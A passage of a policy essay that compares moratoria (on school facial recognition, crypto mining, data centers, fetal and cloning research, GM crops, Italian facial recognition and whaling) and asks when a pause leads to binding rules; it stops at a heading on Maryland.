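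The reasoning about missing evidence is less consistent. Rosa banned facial recognition partly because its benefits were unproven, but let schools adopt methods such as voice or gait recognition even though, according to the order, the concerns about them were unknown because so few schools had used them. Hanemann's point applies here too, because New York schools can't supply evidence about whether facial recognition prevents violence while they are forbidden to use it. Any case for lifting the ban will have to rely on schools in other states.

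### Cryptocurrency mining in New York

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies rely on "proof-of-work" mining, in which computers validate transactions and earn new coins by competing to solve puzzles. This uses a great deal of electricity, and some companies began running fossil-fuel power plants mainly to supply their own mining computers. The best known is Greenidge, which has more than 20,000 computers at a gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake.

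In 2022 New York enacted a two-year moratorium on air permits for power plants that supply cryptocurrency miners directly. The bill, *AN ACT to amend the environmental conservation law* (New York State Assembly, 2021), barred the state's environmental department from issuing new permits, and from renewing old ones if the renewal would allow more electricity to go to mining. Existing plants could keep operating at their current level, and the moratorium did not affect miners who bought power from the grid.

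The act also required the department to prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole industry rather than a single site. The statement had to cover at least ten subjects, including emissions, water, public health and economic benefits. The department had to take comments on a draft for 120 days, hold hearings in eight regions of the state and issue the final version within a year, by November 22, 2023.

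When the pause ended on November 22, 2024, the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation had not published even a draft of the study. It had still been accepting comments on a preliminary outline of what the study should cover until February 9, 2024, eleven weeks after the final study was due. The department announced the finished outline that April (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation, 2024). A month before the pause ended, the environmental law group Earthjustice urged Governor Kathy Hochul to give the department the resources to complete the work (*New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month*, 2024).

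The draft came out in May 2025, six months after permits became available again. Environmental groups were still asking the department to finalize it that October, according to the government watchdog Reinvent Albany (2025). The department appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

The draft would have been useful if it had arrived earlier, although its data were thin. According to *Cryptic No More* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the department used public information to identify eleven mining operations but could not confirm how much electricity they used or whether they relied on proof-of-work, because miners did not have to report either. It assumed that all eleven used proof-of-work and ran at full capacity, and estimated their emissions at three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The draft listed options ranging from disclosure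 requirements to an outright ban. The legislature could have avoided part of the data problem by making miners report their electricity use in the same act that ordered the study.

Legislators did make some use of the draft. When Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles proposed a tax on miners' electricity, they cited the draft's estimate of $10.6 billion in climate damage by 2050 (New York State Assembly, *Krueger, Kelles Introduce Legislation to Establish Cryptocurrency Mining Excise Tax*). The tax would rise to five cents per kilowatt-hour for the largest users. As of December 2026, two years after the moratorium ended, the outcome is quiet resumption, and no statewide rule for mining seems to have replaced the moratorium.

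### What happened to Greenidge

The moratorium was mostly not responsible for the new limits on the Greenidge plant. The state had refused to renew the plant's air permit in 2022 because the plant's emissions conflicted with a 2019 climate law, and the moratorium applied only to later applications.

The pause played a small part in the dispute. In 2024 an official decision upholding the refusal cited the moratorium and the required study as support, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*. The study did not exist yet, so the requirement for it could support the refusal only as a sign that the legislature was worried.

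On November 14, 2024, eight days before the moratorium expired, a court annulled the refusal. The judge agreed that the plant's emissions conflicted with the climate law but held that the department should also have considered whether the plant was justified anyway. The company and the state settled a year later. *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, in the Climate Litigation Database, describes a settlement under which the company would amend its application to include emissions limits and reporting duties as permit conditions. The state granted a five-year permit the same day, according to Gillemot's (2025) Sierra Club article, *DEC Approves Seneca Lake Bitcoin Mining Permit*. The climate law and the lawsuit are enough to explain these limits.

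### Laws that require a work plan

Some states try to get local governments to use a moratorium for study. Washington state law limits a local land-use moratorium to six months, or up to a year if officials develop a work plan for related studies. Officials can renew it for six months at a time, but before each renewal they must hold a public hearing and adopt findings of fact that justify the extension.

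The City of Stanwood, in the same state, has stricter rules for pauses under its shoreline program. Even the first six months require a detailed work plan that the public can inspect, and the council can renew the pause only twice. State law doesn't limit renewals, so a county that keeps holding hearings and writing findings could in principle extend its pause for years.

A work plan is useful mainly because people can check whether officials are following it. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of American local moratoria, advises officials to assign tasks such as drafting an ordinance, name the staff responsible, set milestones and have replacement rules in draft by the middle of the pause. The Washington law requires only that officials have a plan. It does not penalize a council for ignoring the plan, although residents or developers can raise the failure at the next hearing.

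Courts add some pressure, because they may ask what a government did with the time. The US Supreme Court has said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", in a passage reprinted in the legal textbook chapter *Land Use Moratoria*. But in the same case it accepted 32 months as a reasonable time to write a regional plan, so a government that can show steady work has considerable leeway over how long its moratorium lasts.

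Most local pauses do not make such a showing easy. Of the 348 moratoria whose texts Bommarito's project analyzed, 59 percent did not define the activity they stopped, and only about one in five contained detailed findings. These omissions weaken the defense in court. They also weaken the study, because officials who have not specified what they are worried about will have difficulty deciding what to investigate.

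### How the first data-center pauses ended

Local pauses on data centers spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause them, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The usual reason was that local zoning rules did not mention data centers, so officials had no standards for their noise, water use or backup generators.

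Nobody seems to have published a complete count of how these pauses ended. The closest is Bommarito's dataset, also called *Moratorium Nation* (2026), which listed 222 local moratoria as of April 2026:

- 148 were in force
- 24 were pending or proposed
- 50 had been replaced, had expired or had been rescinded

These figures also include pauses on solar farms, wind turbines, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. The total of 50 combines pauses that produced rules with pauses that simply ran out. Local governments had adopted 130 of the 222 pauses in the first four months of 2026, and a typical pause lasts six to twelve months, so the ones that had already ended were mostly older or unusually short.

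Georgia was one of the earliest centers of the movement, and *Georgia Moratoria*, a page of the same dataset, lists a range of outcomes there. Athens-Clarke County adopted a three-month pause in December 2025, extended it by three months in March, and passed new zoning rules on April 7, two months before the extension would have run out. The city of Social Circle also replaced its pause with rules. The pauses in Troup County and Roswell expired, and Polk County extended its pause.

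An extension is not always a sign of failure. When Athens-Clarke extended its pause, the county was discussing a specific zoning amendment, which it adopted five weeks later. DeKalb County, which adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025, also tied an extension to the review of a study, according to GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks public meetings.

Dougherty County's extension is harder to defend. Its commissioners added 180 days to a 45-day pause in August 2026, and officials said there was no limit on how often they could extend it, according to the trade blog TradesmenUp (2026). Forty-five days was probably too short for much of a study. *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports these pauses, recommends at least 180 days.

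GatherGov counted 25 extensions in 2026 among 632 local governments with some formal activity on the subject. That ratio understates how often pauses are extended, because the 632 include 232 governments that had only asked their staff for a study or legal review, and many of the pauses had not yet come up for renewal.

Some pauses ended in bans. Groton, Connecticut, stopped data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet, so its final rule was looser than its pause for buildings between those sizes. St. Charles, Missouri, was among the first cities to pause data centers, according to News From The States (2026). By August 2026, the National League of Cities tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) listed St. Charles among the places with permanent bans.

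Developers have challenged some of the pauses in court. In North Carolina, a company sued Chatham County after spending more than $11 million on a planned data center, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). The company argues that an existing zoning permit gave it a right to build that the pause could not take away. A county in this position has to pay for its legal defense as well as the study.

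Local governments can also adopt new zoning rules without a pause. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data-center market in the world, concluded that state law did not allow it to impose a blanket moratorium. According to Bommarito, it instead changed its zoning to require special approval for data centers. Developers could keep applying while the county wrote its rules, which is the main thing a pause would have prevented.

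### What makes a study count

People who want a pause to produce rules often ask for a budget, a deadline, a named author and a duty to act on the result. New York's mining law had a named author and a precise deadline, but the department still missed the deadline by years. The act attached no consequence to the delay, and the pause would end on the same day regardless of how good the study was or whether it was ever done.

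The act also provided no money for the study. This plausibly caused much of the delay, since an agency with other duties had to investigate an industry that did not report its electricity use. But the evidence for this comes mainly from advocates who were asking for more resources. The timetable was unrealistic in any case, because the department had to plan the study, write it, hold eight hearings and take four months of comments in one year.

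The duty to act seems to have mattered most. In the schools case, the ban could not end without a decision by the commissioner, and the commissioner could not authorize the technology without the report. Anyone who wanted the technology therefore had a reason to press for both the report and the decision. No decision depended on the mining study. Even if the final version had been on time, the legislature could have ignored it, because the act did not require anyone to adopt rules or explain why none were needed. In the worked example, an unused study is worth no more than an unfinished one. Officials can also delay acting on a finished study, as they did for eighteen months after advisers completed their work on the risks of gain-of-function research.

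This comparison involves only two pauses, and the schools decision was easier. The commissioner could give schools a direct order, and a ban on cameras did not threaten any power plants. Tying the end of a pause to a study also has a drawback, since people who like the pause have less reason to finish the study quickly. A reasonable law would keep the activity on hold until the study was complete, fund the study, and name an official who had to issue a decision with reasons within a few months. It would also need to limit the total length of the pause, which the gain-of-function pauses did not do.

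New York has since changed part of its approach. On July 14, 2026, Hochul ordered a pause on permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide pause of its kind (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). In June, the legislature had passed a bill for a one-year pause with an environmental study (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul's order has no fixed period. Applications stay on hold until the state completes its study, so this time a late study will keep developers waiting (Misdary, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, 2026). Those developers may include Greenidge, which has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and wants to turn its cryptocurrency mine into a data center. The environmental department would not say whether the pause covered it.

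The state was still conducting its review on December 1, according to *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026). A month earlier, 24 groups had complained in a statement distributed by readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), that the proposed study dealt mainly with how data centers connect to the electricity grid. They wanted it to cover energy bills, air, water and noise as well. If they are right about the study's scope, the state could finish it and lift the pause but still know little about several of the harms Hochul gave as reasons for the pause.

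## Pauses that bind only some of those who could act

New York's pause on large data centers applies only in New York, so a developer who does not want to wait can build in another state. Most pauses also leave out some of those who could act. A pause's coverage is the share of those able to do the activity who are bound by it. This includes those who could start as well as those already active, because a single newcomer can make a pause fail if nobody has done the activity yet.

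Coverage, the share of companies that pause, can differ from the share of activity that stops. Suppose three of the ten companies that sell a tool to police withdraw it, so coverage is 30 percent. If those three had 5 percent of sales and four-fifths of that business moves to the other seven, police use falls by only 1 percent (0.05 × 0.2). Even if the three had 60 percent of sales, use would fall by 12 percent at the same rate of switching.

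A pause that covers few of those who could act is also less likely to be followed by rules. Virginia's local police accepted conditions on facial recognition because they could not use it at all without a new law. By contrast, a company outside a pause can operate legally whether or not anyone writes rules, and it may be gaining customers from the companies that stopped. Those companies have a reason to want a law, since it would let them return on the same terms as their rivals, but the rivals have good reason to resist it.

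### The facial recognition pauses of 2020

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stepped back from selling facial recognition to police. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Two days later, on June 10, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. The Centre also recorded that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had no plans to sell the technology to police until there was a national law.

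Amazon's pause was set to end on a particular date, and Microsoft's when a particular event occurred. IBM's decision had no condition for ending and was closer to leaving the market. Amazon had already been asking for regulation, and hoped the year-long pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

Congress did not pass any. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before the pause was due to expire, Amazon extended it. The company gave no reason or new end date, Pisani reported for the Associated Press. Amazon's cloud division still listed the moratorium in its service terms in May 2026, almost six years after Amazon announced a one-year pause. Microsoft's condition also remains unmet. In September 2026, five members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and tie some grants to states' passing similar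 bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Under the bill, federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems, a default much like Virginia's in 2021.

Most police departments bought face-scanning technology from firms less well known than the three companies, Pisani noted, and those firms could go on selling it. A department that had been using Rekognition could switch to one of them. Police use continued, since in 2026 the ACLU filed lawsuits in Maryland and Florida over arrests that followed false matches. The ACLU (2021) welcomed Amazon's extension but asked governments to end police use of the technology "regardless which company is selling it".

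Virginia's ban put pressure on local police because it applied to them as buyers, so they could not avoid it by changing suppliers. The company pauses put no comparable pressure on police or on the remaining sellers. The lack of pressure may help explain why no federal law followed, but it is hard to be confident, because Congress might well have failed to act even if every seller had stopped.

### What Amazon's pause left out

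Amazon's announcement referred simply to "police use", with an exception for groups that look for missing children and victims of human trafficking. Six days later, Representative Jimmy Gomez asked the company how it was carrying out the moratorium. Gomez (2020) complained that Amazon had largely ignored the questions he had asked about the technology over nearly two years.

Amazon's written moratorium was narrower than the one it announced. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that an archived copy of the service terms from June 24, 2020, did not mention the moratorium, and that the terms from June 26 onward limited it to criminal investigations. The current terms from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, bar police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations but let them use it to find missing people.

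In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition. The entry described a project to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos, and did not mention comparing faces. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the entry showed a violation, which seems right, because Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. The reporter also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, but Amazon's published reply did not answer this. The FBI declined to comment.

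The service terms suggest that it may not cover them. Apart from the moratorium, they set conditions for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect civil liberties.
- The agency must publicly disclose how it uses facial recognition.
- It may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency involving a threat of death or serious harm.

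These conditions would have little use if the moratorium stopped every such agency, so Amazon may regard "police departments" as a smaller group. It may also be keeping the conditions ready for when the pause ends. They resemble parts of Virginia's law but apply only to Amazon's customers, and Amazon can change them at any time.

Two other disputes concern customers abroad. Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon says it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition and analysis of images of Palestinians (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*).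 The moratorium covers police use, so military use would not break it even if the report is correct.

None of this proves that Amazon broke its word, but Amazon wrote the pause, decided what it covered and is the only party able to check compliance. People who read the June 2020 announcement could reasonably have expected a broader pause.

### Fetal research and the limits of public money

A government can also leave many researchers unrestricted by pausing only the work it funds, as the United States did with virus research in 2014. The longest American example involves research on fetuses and embryos.

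The 1974 moratorium followed press reports about Scandinavian experiments on tissue from aborted fetuses and then the discovery that NIH was supporting some fetal research. After street protests in Washington, the federal health department suspended funding and Congress wrote a moratorium into law. It barred research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, unless the aim was to help that fetus survive. Herzog and Parson call this a four-month moratorium, but in Cook-Deegan's account, the moratorium would end when a national commission made its recommendations, which were due within four months.

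The commission did better than either side had expected. Its executive director, Michael Yesley, recalled that opponents had feared a whitewash and many scientists an overreaction. The commission recommended allowing research that was meant to benefit the fetus or posed minimal risk, and applying the same standard whether or not the woman planned an abortion. The department turned these recommendations into regulations in 1975 and lifted the moratorium. Someone assessing the pause at that point would have recorded binding rules as its outcome.

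The commission recognized that fixed rules would sometimes be too strict, so it proposed a board that could approve exceptions. The regulations also required this Ethics Advisory Board to review any federally funded research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. The board found some IVF research acceptable, but the health secretary never accepted its recommendations. In 1980 the government moved the board's budget to a new presidential commission, which could study ethical questions but did not review individual projects. Federal funding for IVF research therefore stayed blocked without a vote.

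It nearly became possible again around the end of the decade. Health Secretary Otis Bowen intended to create a new board but left office just before he would have signed its charter.

IVF developed anyway, with private centers paying for research from patients' fees, donations and other nonfederal money. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the funding stop had removed the government's most direct way to influence embryo research and infertility treatment. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could not even monitor the work. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, NIH had kept paying for research and could attach rules to the money.

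In 1992, Congress required fertility clinics to report their pregnancy success rates for a consumer guide and told the health department to design an inspection program that states could adopt. The law covered private clinics, but it came twelve years after the board closed and fell far short of the project-by-project review the board would have provided.

The funding stop held back some kinds of research more than others. Herzog and Parson found that the later restrictions on embryonic stem cells did the most damage to early-stage science, which is too far from a treatment or product to attract private investors. A funding ban therefore tends to slow basic research while commercial work continues without federal supervision, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about misuse would want.

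The restrictions may still have given many of their supporters what they wanted. Cook-Deegan notes that legislators renewed them knowing that the same research would continue privately. If their aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for work that many of them considered immoral, the restrictions did not need to cover private laboratories. They failed mainly as a way of controlling the technology.

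### Cloning and the private clinics

The independence of fertility clinics became a practical problem in 1997, after news broke of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Within ten days, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. He also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) ninety days to report. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, immediately agreed to a moratorium but urged Clinton to oppose "any hastily drafted laws".

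NBAC had to decide whether the funding ban and a voluntary pause would be enough. Most of the 32 scientific and professional societies it contacted said attempting to clone a person would be wrong at that time, and researchers had kept to earlier voluntary pauses. But as NBAC's *Legal and Policy Considerations* explains, at least ten American fertility clinics were thought to have the necessary technology, and the professional societies in that field had not joined the American Medical Association in calling such attempts unacceptable. The history of IVF suggested that if enough patients could pay for a new service, some doctor would offer it.

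These clinics risked little by ignoring the pause. State licensing boards were not very vigorous, and membership in a professional society was optional. Malpractice suits were also unlikely, because the people best placed to sue had asked for the procedure. So although most scientific societies supported the pause, it was weakest among the people who had both the equipment and paying customers.

NBAC considered several ways to widen the ban's coverage. One was to give federal grants only to institutions that promised nobody there would attempt cloning. This would extend the ban to an institution's private projects, but not to a clinic that took no federal money. The government had set a similar condition in the 1980s, when institutions could get money for recombinant DNA therapy only if they agreed not to try it on patients before a special review, and NBAC judged compliance excellent. Another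 option was to apply the rules protecting research subjects to all research, public or private, but a clinic could avoid those rules by describing cloning as treatment.

A federal law would close both gaps and also keep doctors from avoiding a ban by moving to a more permissive state. NBAC recommended one lasting three to five years, alongside the funding ban and the voluntary pause. It thought an expiry or review clause was essential because the science was changing quickly and few people would have a strong enough interest in cloning to campaign for repeal.

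Clinton sent Congress a bill for a five-year moratorium on human cloning, and several scientific societies adopted voluntary ones of the same length. In 1998, a scientist announced plans to clone humans before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by claiming authority over human cloning, which would make it illegal to attempt without the agency's approval. Legislators still wanted a statute, but that year's broad Senate bill failed, and no later federal bill passed.

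The FDA's claim extended coverage further than the funding ban or the voluntary pauses, because it applied to private clinics. If the claim is valid, the result is a binding rule that Congress never voted for. Nobody had challenged it by 2016, according to Herzog and Parson, so no court had tested it.

### Forestalling a law or holding the line until one arrives

Herzog and Parson conclude that the voluntary cloning moratoria helped calm the public and "forestall restrictive regulation". The evidence for this is fairly good. Opponents of the 1998 Senate bill argued that the voluntary pauses and the FDA's authority already gave enough protection. Biotechnology companies had likewise followed the NIH guidelines earlier, partly to avoid the stricter rules in congressional bills.

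Even if the scientists' promise to wait helped stop the 1998 bill, disagreement about embryo research probably did more to prevent any law from passing. NBAC's proposal was much narrower than that bill and would not have restricted medical research on cloned embryos, but Congress did not enact it either.

NBAC, by contrast, argued that a voluntary pause can be effective. Scientists can start one immediately, without waiting for a legislature, and usually resent it less than a government ban. It may also last longer than a ban, because people can challenge a law as unconstitutional but have much less basis for challenging a profession's own decision to refrain.

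Cloning is a weak test of this argument. Creating a cloned child in 1997 would have been dangerous and was probably beyond anyone's ability, so most scientists gave up little by promising not to try. Facial recognition is a harder test because by 2020 it worked and customers wanted it. The company pauses did not stop police from using it, because other sellers were already supplying most departments.

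There is little sign that those pauses forestalled laws, either. The ACLU used Amazon's extension to call for a complete end to police use, and Virginia passed its ban in 2021, during the first year of the pause. Pisani reported that by that May at least seven states had restricted government use of the technology in some way. Legislators could see that police had other suppliers, so they had no reason to think Amazon's promise had brought the problem under control.

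A voluntary pause is probably most likely to delay a law when it appears to cover nearly everyone who matters. That appearance can be misleading, as it would have been with cloning if legislators had considered scientific societies but overlooked fertility clinics. People who want a pause to lead to rules should therefore find out early who is outside it and whether any existing authority can reach them. In 1977, federal agencies found that no existing authority covered all recombinant DNA research. In 1998, however, the FDA interpreted its powers more broadly, and fertility clinics could no longer assume that cloning was legal.

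## Extensions and permanent bans

Amazon extended its one-year pause on police use of facial recognition indefinitely. Governments usually set a new end date, but often the original question is still unresolved when that date arrives, and they extend the pause again. Some of these pauses have lasted for decades, and others have become permanent bans.

### Why extension is easy

When a pause is about to end, lawmakers can lift it, extend it, replace it with rules or ban the activity. Extending it takes the least agreement. People who want a ban keep most of what they already have, and people who are unsure avoid responsibility for anything that goes wrong after the activity resumes. Even some supporters of the activity will accept two more years to avoid a vote on a ban. To pass rules, a majority has to agree on who may do what and who pays for any damage, and a bill can lose votes over either.

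An extension still requires somebody to act. California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras expired because its extension fell two votes short. But where most members of a body dislike the alternatives, they can keep renewing a pause with little thought. In 1994 the founders of the World Trade Organization suspended for five years complaints that a country had undermined an intellectual-property treaty without breaking it. Herzog and Parson found that governments had since extended the suspension repeatedly without discussing the substance.

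At some point a renewed pause becomes a ban in practice, but the number of renewals is a poor guide to when, because a study of slow environmental damage might need ten years. A better test is whether someone is still responsible for a task, such as finishing a study or writing a set of rules, that must lead to a decision about lifting the pause. If nobody is, the people who last renewed the pause have no reason to act differently next time, whatever end date the law gives.

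The test is less useful for a first pause with a fixed date, which can end without anyone finishing anything.

### Swiss crops: from five years to twenty-five

In November 2005, 55.6 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, Times Higher Education (2005) reported. A coalition of environmental, consumer and farming groups had proposed it. The moratorium has never covered field trials or the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

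Soon after the vote, the government started a national research program, NFP59, on the benefits and risks of these plants. Its final report was due in mid-2012, well after the moratorium would end. In May 2008 the government therefore decided to ask Parliament for three more years, so that researchers could finish "without political pressure", according to Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*. All the cantons supported the extension, as did farmers', consumer and environmental organizations, but researchers and some business groups opposed it. Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* added that the conditions for growing the crops had to be settled by November 2013, when the extended moratorium would end.

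This first extension passes the test easily, because the researchers had a study to finish and the government had rules to write. In 2012 the researchers reported no evidence that modified plants harmed health or the environment in ways that conventional plants did not, though they expected only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, as part of its agricultural policy for 2014 to 2017, and has extended it three more times since.

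| Extension | New end date | Work still to be done |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2013 | Finish the research and set conditions for growing the crops |
| Second | End of 2017 | Set the conditions |
| Third | End of 2021 | Draft a legal framework, but only if demand appeared |
| Fourth | End of 2025 | Propose a way to authorize new breeding techniques |
| Fifth | End of 2030 | Pass a special law on those techniques |

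The third extension fails the test. The government said doubts remained about coexistence, which means growing modified and conventional crops near each other without mixing them. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, it would draft a legal framework if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. Nobody was responsible for bringing about either change, and it was hard for farmers to show much interest in crops they had never been allowed to try. The government proposed confining modified crops to designated areas, but Parliament rejected that part and kept the extension.

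With the fourth extension, Parliament gave the government the narrower task of proposing, by mid-2024, how to authorize new breeding techniques based on their risk, according to ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. The main one is gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The lower house had earlier refused to exempt gene-edited plants from the moratorium and voted for the extension by 144 to 27, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*.

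No bill had appeared by mid-2024. That September the government announced a special law on the new techniques, which it planned to send to Parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024). A parliamentary committee thought two more years would be enough. Keystone-SDA's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported that the government asked for five and the lower house agreed by 153 to 42. The upper house also agreed in June 2025, with no votes against.

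The longer extension makes another renewal less likely to be needed, but it also removes most of the pressure to finish the law soon. As of early December 2026, no replacement law appeared to have taken effect. If the moratorium runs to its current end date, it will have lasted twenty-five years rather than the five that voters approved.

Switzerland's moratorium is now a pause for gene-edited plants, while the government finishes a law on them. It is in effect a ban on older kinds of modified crops, which that law would not cover. Nobody seems to be preparing a similar law for those crops. Most Swiss people would probably not object. According to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*, 79 percent favored the fourth extension in a survey by a platform financed by the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer, which had every reason to hope for a different result.

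### Italy: a new date among many others

In December 2021 Italy became the first European Union country to temporarily ban private facial recognition cameras in places open to the public. The ban was to last until Parliament passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest, according to EDRi's *Italy introduces a moratorium on video surveillance systems that use facial recognition*. Police could use such systems with the data protection authority's approval, and judicial authorities could use them without it. The data protection authority enforced the ban at least once, when it rebuked two municipalities experimenting with facial recognition and "smart glasses" (Reuters' *Italy outlaws facial recognition tech, except to fight crime* (2022)).

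Parliament later extended the ban to the end of 2025, but no general law had passed by then either. On December 31, 2025, the government issued its annual decree postponing assorted deadlines, which Italians call the *Milleproroghe* ("a thousand extensions"). The decree left out the facial recognition ban, and Parliament added it while converting the decree into a permanent law. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026) extends the ban simply by replacing "31 December 2025" with "31 December 2027". The same law moves deadlines for a register of professional divers and for the allowances of mayors in earthquake zones. The law took effect on March 1, 2026, so the ban had probably lapsed for two months, leaving only general data protection law in force.

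Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups that had campaigned for the extension, welcomed it as minimum protection but continued to seek a total ban.

The police needed their own law because European rules that took effect in February 2025 prohibit them from identifying people in public by face in real time, except in a few situations and only after their country has passed a law on who can authorize it. They had also lost the use of a facial recognition system at Rome's Olympic Stadium. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, found that from 2021 to 2025 the system took seven photographs of each spectator at the entrance and stored them for a week with the ticket details. In May 2025 the data protection authority told the Interior Ministry that the system lacked an adequate legal basis, and the ministry switched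 it off the next day. The moratorium had been in force for most of those years, which suggests that it was poorly enforced against the police.

In September 2025 Italy's Parliament tasked the government with writing rules on police use of AI. The draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), would have let police turn the face of everyone entering a sensitive event into biometric data, keep it for seven days and search it if someone committed a crime. The data protection authority objected that this violated European law. According to Italian news reports that Rijtano cites, the government then changed the text so that cameras would still photograph everyone, but police would create biometric data only after a crime.

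The rules took effect on September 30, 2026. They let police identify people in real time in specified cases if a judicial authority agrees, and they forbid building face databases by mass collection from the web, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Under the version ministers approved in August, police who acted without authorization would have to stop, delete the data and not use the results. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* pointed to a gap, since police could keep data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" and the text did not list those bases.

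The police rules probably leave the moratorium in place for shops and cinemas until the end of 2027 or until Parliament passes a law that covers them. Nobody appears to be responsible for writing one. As in Virginia, and as the agenda-setter model would predict, prohibition by default led to rules where an influential group wanted the technology. The moratorium itself may have contributed little to those rules, because the European prohibition and the stadium dispute would have created the same need for a law without it.

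### European crops: a halt that produced law

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops from about 1999 to 2004. Under a 1990 directive, companies could not sell a new crop without a risk assessment and approval at the European level. The halt began in a political climate much like Switzerland's. By the late 1990s, majorities in several countries disapproved of the technology, and mad cow disease had damaged trust in the food industry.

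The twelve governments that blocked new authorizations in 1999 wanted stricter rules for assessing risks, tracing genetically modified ingredients through the food supply and labeling them. The European Union adopted these rules in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in the spring of 2004.

This pause passes the test throughout. The conditions called for legislation that the European institutions could write, and everyone who wanted approvals, including seed companies and exporting countries, had a reason to want it finished. The United States, Canada and Argentina added outside pressure by challenging the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. Swiss opponents did not need to offer a similar bargain because the Swiss Parliament kept granting them extensions without one.

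The conflict continued because the new rules addressed only some of the objections. Labels help shoppers avoid modified food, but they don't address concerns about the power of large agricultural companies or distrust of the experts assessing the risks. Some of the governments that had blocked approvals also remained opposed. The new laws included procedures for breaking a deadlock, and in practice the European Commission could approve a crop when national governments reached no decision. Opponents therefore lost their joint veto and turned to national bans. When Herzog and Parson wrote, nine countries were still blocking cultivation on their territory.

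In 2015 the European Union accepted a compromise that let each member country opt out of growing genetically modified crops the Union had approved. More than half of the members soon did so. Herzog and Parson had thought the compromise promising, partly because both sides denounced it, and suggested that the long moratorium might have helped by exhausting everyone. On that view, the moratorium helped calm the dispute as well as change the law, though this took about sixteen years.

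### Whaling: a review that changed nothing

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which limits how many whales its members may catch, voted for a moratorium that reduced every commercial limit to zero from 1986. Supporters cited the danger of extinction, poor population data and the cruelty of the hunt. The commission was to reassess the moratorium after its Scientific Committee reported in 1990 on how many whales hunters could safely take.

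The committee reported on time, and its findings were favorable for some populations, but the members refused to lift the moratorium until they had agreed on procedures to make sure whalers respected the limits. The committee's chair resigned over the decision. Talks on the procedures later stalled because countries opposed to whaling kept blocking them, and the moratorium is still in force.

The members are still formally responsible for finishing the procedures, but they cannot do so without countries that oppose resuming whaling under any procedures. A pause that depends on a task stays temporary only if the people responsible for the task would accept its result.

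The voting rule also protects the moratorium, because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling won that majority in 1982, by 25 votes to 7. Since then they have needed only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to keep the limits at zero, and no one has had to vote for a permanent ban.

The ban has not ended all commercial whaling. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan hunted for years under an exception for research, then left the commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Even so, Herzog and Parson found that commercial catches had fallen far below pre-moratorium levels.

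### Maryland: a ban before the deadline

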